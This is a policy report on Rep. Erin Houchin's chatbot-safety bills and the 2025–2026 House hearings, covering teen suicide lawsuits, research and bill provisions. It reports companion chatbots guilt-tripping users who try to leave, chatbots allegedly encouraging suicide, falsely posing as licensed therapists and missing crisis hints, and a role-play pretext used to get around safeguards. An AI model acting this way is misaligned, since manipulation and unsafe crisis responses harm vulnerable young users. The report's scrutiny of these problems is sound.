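# Erin Houchin on AI chatbots and children at House Energy and Commerce hearings

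## The hearings and the teenage deaths they discussed

Erin Houchin, a Republican member of the US House of Representatives, wrote two bills on AI chatbots and minors, the AWARE Act and the SAFE BOTs Act. Both went through the House Energy and Commerce Committee between November 2025 and March 2026, while the committee also heard evidence on how chatbots affect young users. Members repeatedly discussed two deaths. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with a character on the app Character.AI. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after confiding in OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. The families of both boys filed lawsuits.

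### Houchin's seat and her caucus

Houchin represents Indiana's 9th district, in southern Indiana. According to Ballotpedia's *Erin Houchin*, she sat in the Indiana Senate from 2014 to 2022 and entered the US House in January 2023. Her congressional office lists her on the Rules, Budget, Education and Workforce, and Energy and Commerce committees. Energy and Commerce matters most for chatbots because it handles consumer protection, including oversight of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

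At a hearing on 18 November 2025, Houchin announced the Bipartisan Kids Online Safety Caucus, which she founded with Jake Auchincloss, a Democrat from Massachusetts. A caucus is a voluntary group of members with a shared interest, and it cannot amend a bill or bring one to a vote. In *Chatbot Congressional Hearing*, a transcript published by the transcription company Rev, Houchin describes a forum that would keep members up to date and put them in touch with researchers, parents, schools and industry. Auchincloss had already joined her in introducing the AWARE Act.

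Houchin won a third term on 3 November 2026 (Eagle Country 99.3, *Erin Houchin Re-Elected to Third Term, Thanks Hoosiers*), defeating the Democrat Brad Meyer (Baumgarth, 2026, *Houchin wins third term in Congress convincingly*). But Republicans lost the House, and on 10 November they chose Jim Jordan of Ohio as minority leader (Parry and Castro, 2026, *Jim Jordan elected House Minority Leader after GOP midterm losses*). From January 2027 Houchin will sit in the minority, and Democrats will chair the committee and decide which bills get a hearing.

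### How the sessions work

A House hearing collects information and ends without a vote on any bill. The committee invites witnesses, who submit written testimony and then have five minutes each to summarize it aloud. Each member then has five minutes, including the time witnesses take to answer. Members do not have to ask questions. On 2 December 2025, Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, spent his whole turn arguing for his own bill on disappearing messages and said he would send his questions in writing. Because time is so short, a member's turn is better evidence of what that member wants on the record than of how hard the member pressed a witness.

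Most hearings take place in a subcommittee. Members from outside the subcommittee may take part with permission, which Congress calls "waiving on", and usually speak after the regular members. Houchin waived on to the 18 November hearing and spoke more than three hours into the recording, which includes a long break for House floor votes.

At a markup, the chair calls up a bill, the clerk reads its title, and members debate it, offer amendments and vote on whether to advance it. Unlike a hearing, a markup has no witness panel. Four sessions are relevant to Houchin's work on chatbots.

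| Date | Body | Session | Business |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations | Hearing | Risks and benefits of AI chatbots |
| 2 December 2025 | Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade | Hearing | 19 child safety bills, including Houchin's two on chatbots |
| 11 December 2025 | Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade | Markup | 18 bills, all of which went on to the full committee |
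| 5 March 2026 | Full Energy and Commerce Committee | Markup | The KIDS Act, the package that absorbed both of Houchin's chatbot bills |

House Energy and Commerce Committee chairman Brett Guthrie of Kentucky and subcommittee chairman John Joyce of Pennsylvania said in *Chairmen Guthrie and Joyce Announce Oversight and Investigations Hearing* (2025) that some chatbot providers had taken steps on safety but that more oversight was needed. They called two psychiatrists, Marlynn Wei and John Torous, and a privacy researcher, Jennifer King of Stanford. All three testified under oath. The panel included no one from a chatbot company or a bereaved family.

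The December hearing had a wider subject and a different panel, with witnesses from a social media safety group, a technology think tank, a software trade association and a civil liberties organization. Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, objected that the panel lacked a parent, a young person and a psychologist or pediatrician, although several parents were sitting in the audience. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2025), the hearing transcript published on the news site Tech Policy Press, shows that she was right about the panel. So at these two hearings, members discussed the deaths of Setzer and Raine from what they had read or heard elsewhere, and no one in the room could check the details.

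### Companion and general-purpose chatbots

Wei sorted chatbots relevant to mental health by how their makers market them. General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, offer broad assistance, though many people also use them for emotional support. Companion chatbots are sold as friends, romantic partners or characters. A smaller group of therapy chatbots targets mental health directly. In a memo for the hearing, Republican staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2025) made nearly the same distinction but called the companion products "entertainment" chatbots, with Character.AI as their example. They noted that the Food and Drug Administration had not approved any chatbot to diagnose or treat a mental disorder.

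Wei considered companion chatbots the riskiest. She cited a safety test in which they responded appropriately to teenagers' mental health emergencies 22% of the time, against 83% for general-purpose chatbots. Another study she cited found that five out of six companions used guilt or emotional pressure when a user tried to leave the conversation. General-purpose chatbots still failed to respond appropriately to about one emergency in six, and far more people use them. Torous told the subcommittee that, by OpenAI's figures, more than a million people a week have conversations with ChatGPT that include explicit signs of possible suicide planning.

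The categories also describe products better than they describe how teenagers use them. Wei said teenagers often come to a chatbot for homework and then start using it for other things. The staff memo cites a fall 2024 Pew Research Center survey in which 26% of teenagers had used ChatGPT for schoolwork. Torous said the safeguards that work at the start of a conversation tend to fade when it runs over days, weeks or months. A teenager can thus end up with something close to a companion without ever opening a companion app. Setzer's case involves a companion chatbot and Raine's a general-purpose one, so a law that covered only companion chatbots would miss one of the two cases members cited.

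### Sewell Setzer III and Character.AI

Setzer was a ninth grader in Orlando. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in federal court in Florida in October 2024. She also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders. Her son had been talking to a chatbot that played a character from a television series. Garcia alleges that the chatbot encouraged him to end his life and engaged him in sexualized conversation, and that the company designed the product to appeal to children.

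Character Technologies expressed sorrow at the death but contested the claims. It asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot produces. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the suit proceed and said she was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech. Her ruling did not decide whether Garcia's account was true. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle on undisclosed terms. A settlement means that no jury will weigh the evidence about what the chatbot contributed to the death.

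Besides Garcia's suit, the committee's staff listed two others against Character.AI, one from the family of a 13-year-old girl who died by suicide and one over a 14-year-old girl who attempted it after her mother took the app away. In late October 2025, three weeks before the first House hearing, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. It declared bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported that month in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. According to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, a buyer won the platform in early December with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval and excluding minors' accounts and data.

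### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Raine's parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court in August 2025. Their son had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous autumn. They allege that the chatbot became his closest confidant, gave him information about suicide methods, and discouraged him from turning to his family. They also allege that OpenAI built a product whose design fostered dependence and released it without adequate safety testing.

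OpenAI answered in November 2025, a week before the second House hearing, and denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. The company argued that Raine had shown signs of suicidal thinking before he used the product and that he had broken its terms of use, which bar minors from using it without a parent's consent and prohibit bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

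That last figure matters for legislation, however a court judges it, because crisis referrals are among the most common proposals for making chatbots safer. A referral shows a user who raises suicide how to reach a hotline or other human help. If OpenAI's count is right, Raine received referrals repeatedly and the conversations continued. The family's case depends on what else the chatbot told him between referrals. No court had ruled on these competing accounts when House members began citing them.

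### Who cited the two deaths

Guthrie described both cases on 18 November 2025 without naming either boy. He said a 14-year-old took his life after "weeks of chatting" with AI companions, and that a 16-year-old's chatbot had moved from helping with schoolwork to advising him on suicide methods. He also described a 56-year-old man who killed his mother and himself after long exchanges with an agreeable chatbot. Joyce mentioned the 14-year-old again during his questions and said the chats had lasted months, which fits Garcia's account better.

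Two Democrats named the teenagers on 2 December. Darren Soto of Florida told Setzer's story and noted that Garcia had testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee in September. Robin Kelly of Illinois mentioned Raine when she asked how to keep chatbots from trying to diagnose or treat children.

Kelly and Soto described the deaths differently. Kelly said that Raine ended his life "after seeking emotional support from ChatGPT", which describes a sequence of events. Soto said that Setzer died after a chatbot prompted him, which is closer to the claim in Garcia's lawsuit. Joel Thayer, the think tank's witness, went further and told the subcommittee that chatbots had already caused some child deaths by encouraging suicide. The psychiatrists had been more careful. Torous referred to lawsuits "alleging" that chatbots contributed to deaths, and called for research into why some people take their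 own lives after extended use.

Houchin named neither boy when she spoke at the two hearings. On 18 November she referred to "heartbreaking stories" that called for action by the committee. On 2 December she said that parents who had lost a child, some of them in the room, had moved her deeply. That second remark referred to more than chatbots. The bereaved parents whom other speakers identified in the audience, including Sam Chapman, Rose Bronstein and Joanne Bogard, had lost children to drugs bought through social media, to cyberbullying, or after a dangerous video challenge. Houchin spoke that day about both social media accounts and AI, and she treated them as parts of one problem.

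The subcommittee voted on the bills at a markup nine days later. *US House Subcommittee Advances 18 Child Online Safety Bills* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that Houchin's two chatbot bills advanced with the rest, while Democrats objected to the package's effect on state laws.

### The FTC inquiry

The FTC had opened its own investigation before the House committee met. On 11 September 2025 it sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, asking how they test companion chatbots for harm to minors, how they limit children's use and what they tell parents. It acted under section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which lets the agency compel companies to answer questions for a study without accusing them of breaking the law. Such a study normally ends in a report, and any penalty would require a separate case.

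At the November hearing, Joyce said he hoped the inquiry would show how to make the technology safer, and Houchin presented the AWARE Act as a way to turn its findings into guidance for families. The FTC had published no findings by then. For its earlier study of social media and video streaming companies, the agency sent orders in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. At that pace, its findings on chatbots would arrive in mid-2029. Castor placed the earlier report in the record of the December hearing.

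## What Houchin said and asked on 18 November 2025

Houchin's turn lasted just under five minutes, and she spent more than half of it on a statement. She then asked the psychiatrist Marlynn Wei four questions and asked the other witnesses none. Wei's four answers together took about a minute, according to the time stamps in the Rev transcript.

### Her statement

Houchin began by saying that, within a year, AI companions had become a normal part of many students' lives as tutors, coaches and confidants, often without adults noticing. *Testimony of Marlynn Wei, M.D., J.D* cited a 2025 Common Sense Media report in which 72% of teenagers had tried an AI companion at least once. This gives Houchin's claim some support, but trying a companion once doesn't make it a normal part of life. Republican staff had warned in the House Energy and Commerce Committee memo that there was little data on how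 many users were under 18 or how long people spent with chatbots.

Houchin said she welcomed innovation but rejected "innovation without standards". She said children deserve the same "safety mindset" online that adults bring to car seats, playgrounds and stranger danger. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subcommittee on O&I Holds Hearing on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbots* includes the line in almost the same words, so the transcript is reliable here.

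Her comparison combines two ways of protecting children. Manufacturers must build car seats to a federal safety standard, while adults teach children about stranger danger. Houchin wanted both kinds of protection. The AWARE Act, which she had introduced on 15 September according to Ripon Advance's *Houchin sponsors bipartisan AWARE Act to educate public on AI chatbots*, addresses teaching through FTC guidance for families. She said she was preparing another bill to address the products themselves.

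She mainly wanted that bill to require disclosure. She said that people, especially minors, should know "at all times" when they are talking to a chatbot, with "no fine print, no confusion, and no unsafe persuasion". She also said that any product young users can access should meet basic safety standards, which she did not describe. That wording covers general-purpose chatbots as well as companion chatbots.

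John Torous, the other psychiatrist, had already told members that a notice could stay on the screen the whole time and would cost companies little. Wei agreed that without a notice a user would find it very hard to tell a chatbot from a person, but she doubted that one would help people with delusions about a chatbot. She also wrote that there was "little to no research" suggesting that disclosures reduce emotional dependence or overuse. *Conversational AI and young people's mental health* (2026) argues that there is still no clear evidence that reminders make conversations safer, or that people get into trouble because they mistake the chatbot for a human. Houchin did not ask Wei about disclosure.

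Houchin also said that chatbots should never impersonate real people. This could mean claiming to be human, copying a particular person or posing as a licensed professional, and the committee had examples of each. The staff memo describes a 76-year-old man who died of injuries suffered on his way to meet a chatbot that had told him it was a real woman and given him an address. Wei wrote that some AI characters mimic real people, living or dead. Torous described a chatbot that gave out a real therapist's license number. Taken literally, Houchin's rule would also stop a chatbot from playing Abraham Lincoln for a history class. The bill she later wrote is narrower on this point, and her office describes a ban on falsely claiming to be a licensed professional.

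### Her four questions

Houchin first asked which tools would best educate parents, guardians and teachers. Wei said parents would like a single place to look up the mental health risks of the chatbot their child uses, perhaps with ratings from an independent platform. This would go further than general guidance, which can explain how to spot an unsafe chatbot but leaves parents to assess their child's chatbot themselves.

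Ratings would also need data that companies mostly don't disclose. Wei began her answer with "once we have the information", and she had earlier told Rick Allen, a Georgia Republican, that Congress should make companies disclose how often users reach a crisis and how the companies respond. Just before Houchin spoke, Torous had described a small working example, a free website where his team lists mental health apps and summarizes what each claims to do with users' data. He said doing the same for AI would be much harder.

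Houchin then asked how chatbots might influence young users' social and emotional skills. Wei said nobody knew yet, but called it concerning that some children might be withdrawing and spending less time with people in person. Houchin said she had seen this in her own children, whose social circle was often online.

Research since then has not settled the question. Most of the studies reviewed in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) measured AI use and mental health at a single moment, so they cannot show which came first. One study that followed Chinese adolescents over time found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. If that holds elsewhere, some of the withdrawal Wei described may be a reason teenagers turn to chatbots rather than a result of using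 them. The purpose of use also seems to matter. In studies mainly of university students and other young adults, poorer mental health was associated with using AI for companionship or emotional support, but generally not with using it to learn.

Her third question was whether developers could make chatbots safer for teenagers and other vulnerable groups. Wei listed parental controls, age assurance (estimating or checking a user's age), and default limits such as refusing to discuss suicide methods. Some companies had already begun adopting such measures. Wei had told Joyce, the chairman, that OpenAI would no longer let users it identified as teenagers get around its limits by claiming, for example, to be researching poisons for a production of *Romeo and Juliet*. Parental controls varied. According to the staff memo, ChatGPT alerted parents to signs of serious danger without showing them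 the conversations, while Snapchat let a child switch off a parent's access at any time.

Age assurance is the hardest of Wei's suggestions to carry out. Earlier in the hearing, she relayed a colleague's warning that age checks are "not very reliable", and that the reliable ones need biometric data such as face scans. To use those, a company would have to collect more sensitive data from children to protect them. Houchin did not pursue this, although any law that protects only minors depends on companies knowing which users are minors.

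Her last question came closest to a specific legal duty. She asked whether it would help if a chatbot directed users to a suicide hotline when it recognized signs of danger. "Yes, at minimum," Wei said, provided the referral was quick and easy to use. She added that some people wanted human intervention in higher-risk cases, so that getting help did not depend on the user clicking a button.

Like Wei, Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, call a crisis referral a bare minimum. They say that giving a suicidal young person a phone number or website is not enough, and cite research on adults who had used chatbots during a crisis. None reported using a crisis line, despite the chatbots' referrals, and some found the referral distressing. Nobody has tested whether teenagers respond differently. They propose research on a "warm handoff", in which the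 chatbot connects the user directly to a human counselor. All four authors work for Crisis Text Line, which provides human counseling by text, so they have an interest in this proposal, but the evidence against relying on referrals alone does not depend on it.

Houchin's question also assumed that the chatbot would detect the danger. A duty to show a hotline number would not help a teenager whose hints the chatbot misses. In her opening statement, Wei had described a chatbot that missed the danger when a user wrote that they had just lost their job and asked which bridges in New York City were taller than 25 meters. The chatbot said it was sorry about the job and named two bridges. Zuromski and colleagues report that chatbots have become better at handling explicit statements about suicide from simulated teenagers but still miss hints, especially when a user spreads them over several messages.

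Houchin closed by saying that innovation succeeds only when families have confidence in the tools their children use. She said this meant "relying on proof instead of promises" and making sure that parents, not platforms, are in control. She did not say what would count as proof or who would have to supply it. One possible answer, from Wei's written testimony, is to have chatbots marketed for mental health tested independently, and retested as the models change. The same standard could apply to the safeguards. An always-visible notice may burden companies so little that Congress could require it without proof that it works, but Congress could also require companies to measure its effect.

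### The studies behind Wei's figures

Wei's comparison of 22% with 83% comes from *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025). The researchers chose 25 of the most visited chatbots, 15 companion and 10 general-purpose, and excluded pornographic products and those built for mental health. Using standard prompts, one researcher played a teenager in three situations involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use. Two pediatricians then graded the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

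| Chatbot's response | Companion chatbots (45 conversations) | General-purpose chatbots (30 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | 10 (22%) | 25 (83%) |
| Empathetic | 19 (42%) | 28 (93%) |
| Recognized the need for more care | 18 (40%) | 27 (90%) |
| Referred the user to a specific resource | 5 (11%) | 22 (73%) |

Wei called these situations mental health emergencies. That label is too narrow for sexual assault and substance use, but this makes little difference to the result because scores were similar across all three. The gap between the companion chatbots and the others is more certain than the exact percentages. Only a top mark on a three-point scale counted as appropriate, so the companions' other 35 responses may include mediocre ones as well as dangerous ones. Each chatbot was also tested on each situation only once, and Torous told the panel that chatbots can answer the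 same message differently each time. Still, the companion chatbots did worse on every measure, including empathy, which is much of what their makers sell. Only nine of the 25 chatbots had any age check, and the researchers counted asking for a date of birth as one.

The claim that five out of six companions use guilt or emotional pressure comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025). The researchers tested six popular apps with 200 conversations each. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a goodbye and recorded the reply. They counted replies that, for example, made the user feel guilty for leaving, hinted at something the user would miss, or ignored the goodbye.

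"Five out of six" therefore refers to the number of apps, not the share of conversations. The share of goodbyes that drew a manipulative reply was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, a wellness app called Flourish, produced none in 200 attempts. This matters for regulation because it suggests that a company can offer a companion chatbot without these tactics.

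De Freitas and colleagues also tested whether the tactics work. In one experiment, 1,161 US adults talked for 15 minutes to a chatbot the researchers had built, then said goodbye. On average, people stayed another 16 seconds after an ordinary farewell and 98 seconds after the chatbot said it wanted to tell them "one more thing." Curiosity and anger explained the extra engagement, but guilt and enjoyment did not. The delays were short and the participants' average age was 42, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a lonely 14-year-old would react.

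Wei's other figures were more mixed. She cited a preprint by Moore and colleagues in which general-purpose models responded appropriately to prompts about suicide, delusions and similar symptoms 60% to 80% of the time, compared with 93% for licensed therapists. She also described a trial by Heinz and colleagues in which a chatbot built for therapy reduced symptoms of depression by 51% over eight weeks. She told members that the trial could not show how the chatbot compares with a human therapist because the comparison group was on a waiting list.

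Studies from 2026 broadly support Wei's warning about companion chatbots, though they also show that pressure to stay can be gentler than a guilt trip. Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) said their companions ended each turn with another question. One user's companion would send him off to school and say it wanted to hear about his day after he finished studying. A rule against manipulation could fairly easily cover "Please don't leave," but an invitation to talk later is much harder to prohibit. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared responses to vulnerable users over four weeks. Replika kept asking questions and stayed present, while GPT-4.1, OpenAI's general-purpose model, asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions over time and more often set limits or referred them elsewhere. The study does not establish which approach helped users more.

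### What she did not ask

Houchin's questions mostly sought support for safeguards she already favored. Two months after introducing the AWARE Act, she asked how to educate parents. She was preparing a bill with a hotline requirement when she asked whether a hotline prompt would help. Wei agreed with her, but Houchin did not take up the parts of Wei's answers that would have complicated the bills, such as the missing data and the case for human intervention.

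This can still help a member trying to pass legislation. LaCasse, in *US House subcommittee seeks answers to mental health issues*, judged from the whole hearing that there was ample room for a bipartisan bill. But the exchange added little to what the committee already knew.

Houchin did not ask about liability or the use of data, but other members did. Gary Palmer, an Alabama Republican, asked what liability a company would face if it failed to fix a known danger and someone then committed violence. Wei said product liability law might extend to chatbots in some states, and that a claim over a failure to intervene could depend on whether the risk was reasonably foreseeable. Lori Trahan, Lizzie Fletcher and Rick Allen asked about the use of people's conversations as data. Houchin mentioned privacy only as a topic for the AWARE Act's guidance.

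Houchin's biggest omission was design that aims to keep people talking. She had condemned "unsafe persuasion" in her statement, and Wei had brought evidence of it to the hearing. Paul Tonko, a New York Democrat, was the one who asked Wei what could stop the manipulative goodbyes. She said companies should design for healthier boundaries and not purely for engagement. That would affect how they make money, since longer use can bring in more advertising and subscription revenue, an incentive that a notice or a hotline number doesn't remove.

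Houchin also had no company witness to question. The staff memo lists safeguards that Character.AI, Snap, Meta, Google, OpenAI and xAI had announced, and says it was unclear whether they would protect children adequately. Character.AI had added a pop-up with a suicide hotline number in December 2024. A company witness could have told Houchin how often users saw such a message and how many of them sought help.

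## The duties Houchin would place on AI companies

Houchin introduced the SAFE BOTs Act on 5 December 2025, about two weeks after telling the November hearing that a second chatbot bill was coming. The bill would give companies five duties toward minors. They would have to disclose that the chatbot is an AI system, keep it from posing as a licensed professional, and show a suicide hotline when a minor brings up suicide. They would also have to make the chatbot suggest a break after three hours and adopt policies on sexual content, gambling and drugs. The House passed a revised version on 29 June 2026 as part of the KIDS Act package. The duties would begin a year after the package became law.

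### Her case for fixed rules

Houchin made her fullest argument at the 11 December markup. According to the transcript Hendrix published, she said children form "real emotional attachments" to chatbots that can "mimic authority, appear trustworthy and respond at all hours". She said many minors don't realize they are talking to software, which makes its advice more dangerous when it tries to persuade them. She also argued that nothing guarantees a chatbot will point a child in serious trouble to real help, and that parents are "quite simply outmatched".

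Two experts supported parts of this argument at a 26 November webcast where Houchin spoke, which Broadband Breakfast covered in *Panel Weighs New Guardrails for AI Chatbots* (2025). Jenny Radesky, a pediatrician at the University of Michigan, said young people often think humanlike technologies are alive and tend to trust them too much. Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media said only about 37% of parents know that their teenagers use AI.

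The best reason to put duties on companies is that a company can show a child a notice or a hotline number at two in the morning, when a parent may be asleep. With fixed rules, a company also knows in advance what it must do. Without them, the main test of a product's safety may be a lawsuit after a child has died.

When the full committee took up the KIDS Act on 5 March 2026, Houchin described a 14-year-old who died after talking for months to a chatbot. She said it "validated his most troubling thoughts" and did not direct him to real help, as quoted in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Full Committee Markup Recap*. The details match Sewell Setzer's case, although the excerpt doesn't name him. Houchin presented as fact what his mother had only alleged in her lawsuit. Houchin's bill requires the referral to help that she said was missing, but it has no rule against validating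 a child's suicidal thoughts.

Houchin's subcommittee held a hearing on AI regulation on 21 May 2025. The official record, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026), includes a news article about the Setzer lawsuit but does not list Houchin among the members present.

### Who is covered and who enforces the rules

All five duties apply to chatbots marketed to consumers, including companion chatbots and general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. A company does not count as a chatbot provider just because its website has an incidental chat function, such as a store's customer service assistant.

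A minor is anyone under 17, so Setzer, at 14, and Adam Raine, at 16, would have qualified. The definition excludes 17-year-olds, although the KIDS Act's privacy rules protect teenagers until they turn 18.

Companies owe these duties only to users they know are minors, and the definition of "know" has broadened since Houchin's original bill. That bill, the US House of Representatives' *SAFE BOTs Act* (2025), required actual knowledge or "willful disregard", meaning deliberately ignoring the signs. The version the House passed, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), also covers users who the company "should have known" were minors. A company that carelessly overlooked a user's messages about ninth grade might have escaped liability under the first standard but could be liable under the second. The KIDS Act uses both standards in different places, as the Congressional Research Service's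 *The House Passes the KIDS Act* explains, and its chatbot rules now use the stricter one.

Both versions say that providers need not collect any information about age that they don't already collect in the normal course of business. This spares children from face scans and identity checks, but a company that asks few questions has less reason to know how old its users are. The FTC and the courts would have to work out how much a company should infer from a user's conversations.

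Another of Houchin's bills, the Parents Over Platforms Act, would make app stores and developers share responsibility for age assurance, according to Office of Rep. Erin Houchin's *Houchin Highlights Legislative Push to Protect Children Online* (2025). She leads the bill with Jake Auchincloss. The House did not include it in the KIDS Act.

The FTC would enforce all five duties and could seek penalties, as it can for violations of its rules on unfair or deceptive practices. State attorneys general could also sue to stop a violation or win damages for residents. They would have to notify the FTC, and they could not sue a company over a violation while a federal case about it was pending. Houchin's original bill let states choose between state and federal court, but the House-passed version allows these suits only in federal court. Neither version lets families sue under the Act, though the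 House-passed one leaves state product liability claims in place.

### Disclosure and false credentials

Houchin told the 2 December hearing that her bill would ensure that "kids always know that they're talking to software", according to Hendrix. The bill requires a notice only when a minor first interacts with the chatbot and whenever the minor asks whether it is an AI system. The notice must be conspicuous and in plain language a minor can understand. But a teenager who talks to the same companion every day for six months might never see the notice again after the first day. A label that stayed on the screen would come closer to what Houchin promised.

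On 11 December she also said that chatbots would have to tell minors that a chatbot cannot give licensed professional advice. The bill's official title mentions such a notice, but neither its requirements nor those in the House-passed version include one.

The rule on credentials is also narrower than Houchin's description. She said at the November webcast that chatbots should never "act like a therapist or a doctor or an adviser", especially when they are talking to minors. The bill prohibits a company from giving a minor a chatbot that falsely states that it is a licensed professional. That would cover the chatbot John Torous described in November, which gave out a real therapist's license number. The rule would not stop a chatbot that never claimed to be licensed from discussing a child's symptoms and recommending treatment. It is less clear whether the rule would cover a character named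 "Therapist" that says nothing about a license.

A ban as broad as Houchin's wording could stop a general-purpose chatbot from helping a student choose a college, because acting like an adviser is much of what such a chatbot does. That is a good reason not to write her words directly into law, but the narrower rule doesn't cover a lot of therapy-like conversation.

### Crisis referrals

A company must tell a minor how to contact a suicide and crisis hotline whenever the minor "prompts the chatbot about suicide or suicidal ideation". Houchin has described this duty more broadly. In December she said it would apply when a minor raises self-harm, and in March she said "self-harm or suicide".

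The trigger does not mention self-harm. Some people injure themselves without intending to die, so the omission could matter. "Suicidal ideation" would be hard to read as including self-harm, because the same legislation lists the two separately among the subjects of a federal study. Adding "or self-harm" would make the rule match Houchin's description of it.

In another way, the trigger is very broad. A student who asks about the deaths in *Romeo and Juliet* is asking about suicide, and a cautious company might show the hotline number then. That would do little harm, but a student who sees the message during homework may find it easier to ignore later. The bill also doesn't explain how a company should treat hints, which chatbots often miss.

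If OpenAI's account of Raine's conversations is right, ChatGPT was already referring him to help, so this duty would have changed little in his case.

### Prompts to take a break

The bill would require companies to have reasonable policies to ensure that a chatbot advises a minor to take a break once a "continuous and uninterrupted interaction" has lasted three hours. It does not define that phrase. A twenty-minute dinner break might restart the three-hour count, and a teenager who talked to a chatbot for two hours every morning and two hours every night might never get the advice.

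Three hours is a long time to go without a break prompt. On 11 December Houchin promised "a more reasonable timeframe for break prompts" but did not say whether she meant a shorter or a longer one. The House-passed version keeps the original three hours.

### Sexual content, gambling and drugs

The last duty, which is the most flexible, requires companies to have "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" to address certain harms to minors but allows them to choose the methods. One company might rely on filters, while another might have staff review conversations. This lets companies adapt as the technology changes, but parents can be less sure what a company will do.

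The list of harms changed considerably before the House passed the bill. The original version covered sexual material harmful to minors, which it defined as pictures, video and other visual depictions. This left out written sexual conversations, even though Setzer's mother had alleged that a chatbot had them with her son. The House-passed version refers instead to "sexual exploitation and abuse", defined by a list of federal crimes that includes child pornography, sex trafficking, and enticing a minor into illegal sexual activity. It no longer mentions pornography that is legal for adults, and it does not clearly cover written sexual role-play.

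Rep. Erin Houchin's office said in *Houchin Bills to Protect Children from AI Dangers Pass Energy & Commerce* (March 2026) that companies would need policies to prevent minors from accessing sexual content. The June wording no longer supports such a broad claim.

The House-passed version targets the promotion of gambling, drugs, tobacco and alcohol to minors, not every discussion of them. It also does not require companies to block information about preventing or reducing these harms, so a chatbot could still help a 15-year-old quit vaping.

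Suicide and self-harm are missing from the list. The SAFE BOTs Act would require a company to show a hotline number when a minor mentioned suicide, but it would not require the company's chatbot to refuse questions about methods. Marlynn Wei had recommended such refusals to Houchin in November.

### How the bill changed

The US House of Representatives' *Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act* (2026) is the intermediate version of the package that the committee took up in March. The committee amended it before approving it on 5 March, and the House passed a further negotiated version in June. Houchin did not speak in the June floor debate.

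| Provision | Introduced, 5 December 2025 | Taken up in committee, 5 March 2026 | Passed by the House, 29 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of a minor | Under 17 | Under 17 | Under 17 |
| What the company must know about age | Actual knowledge or willful disregard | Actual knowledge or willful disregard | Knew or should have known |
| Trigger for a crisis referral | Suicide or suicidal ideation | Suicide or suicidal ideation | Suicide or suicidal ideation |
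| Break prompt | After 3 hours | After 3 hours | After 3 hours |
| Policies on sexual content | Visual material harmful to minors | Access to visual material harmful to minors | Sexual exploitation and abuse, defined by federal crimes |
| Policies on gambling, drugs, tobacco and alcohol | Gambling; sale, distribution or use of the substances | Promotion to minors | Promotion to minors |

At the December markup, Houchin said she was working with Democrats to make the definitions more precise and protect informational discussion. The March text did both to some extent. The change to "should have known" probably matters most, because it affects whether a teenager gets any of the five protections. The new wording on sexual content works in the opposite direction.

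### A four-hour conversation

Suppose a 15-year-old girl opens a companion app at 8 p.m. and talks to one chatbot until midnight. At 10 p.m. she tells it that she has been hurting herself. Under the House-passed version, the company's duties would depend on details she might not think about.

The first is her age. If she gave her real date of birth when she signed up, the company knows she is a minor. If she claimed to be 19 but often talks about her ninth-grade teachers, the FTC could argue that the company should have known. If she lied about her age and nothing else revealed it, the company would owe her none of the five duties.

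Suppose the company does know. At 8 p.m. it must tell her that she is talking to an AI system if this is her first interaction with the chatbot, but not if she also talked to it yesterday. If she asks at 9 p.m. whether the chatbot is an AI, the company must tell her again.

The company has no clear duty to act on her message at 10 p.m. She has mentioned self-harm but not suicide, so the company could argue that it did not have to show a hotline number. A careful company would show one anyway, since doing so takes almost no effort and she may be in more danger than her message suggests. If she then writes that she no longer wants to live, the company must show her the hotline information. It does not have to alert her parents, connect her to a counselor or stop the role-play.

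Under the SAFE BOTs Act, the chatbot must advise her to take a break at 11 p.m. if the conversation has been continuous. She can ignore the advice, and the chatbot can keep asking her questions. The act also doesn't prohibit the chatbot from making her feel guilty when she says goodbye at midnight.

The House-passed version would give this girl a few useful interruptions, but the company would decide how the chatbot responds to her between them. A company could therefore follow every rule and still have its chatbot respond badly that night, or it could do far more than the law requires.

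### What the government would do

The AWARE Act, Houchin's other chatbot bill, places no duties on companies. It directs the FTC to publish educational resources for parents, educators and minors on the risks and benefits of chatbots, privacy and data collection, and how parents can support safe use. The resources must be modeled on Youville, an existing FTC program. Houchin told the December hearing that the guidance would explain which red flags to look for and where to go for help. The bill would allow both but doesn't specifically require either.

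The original AWARE Act gave the FTC 180 days to produce this material. The House-passed version allows a year, so families might not get the material until the companies' duties take effect.

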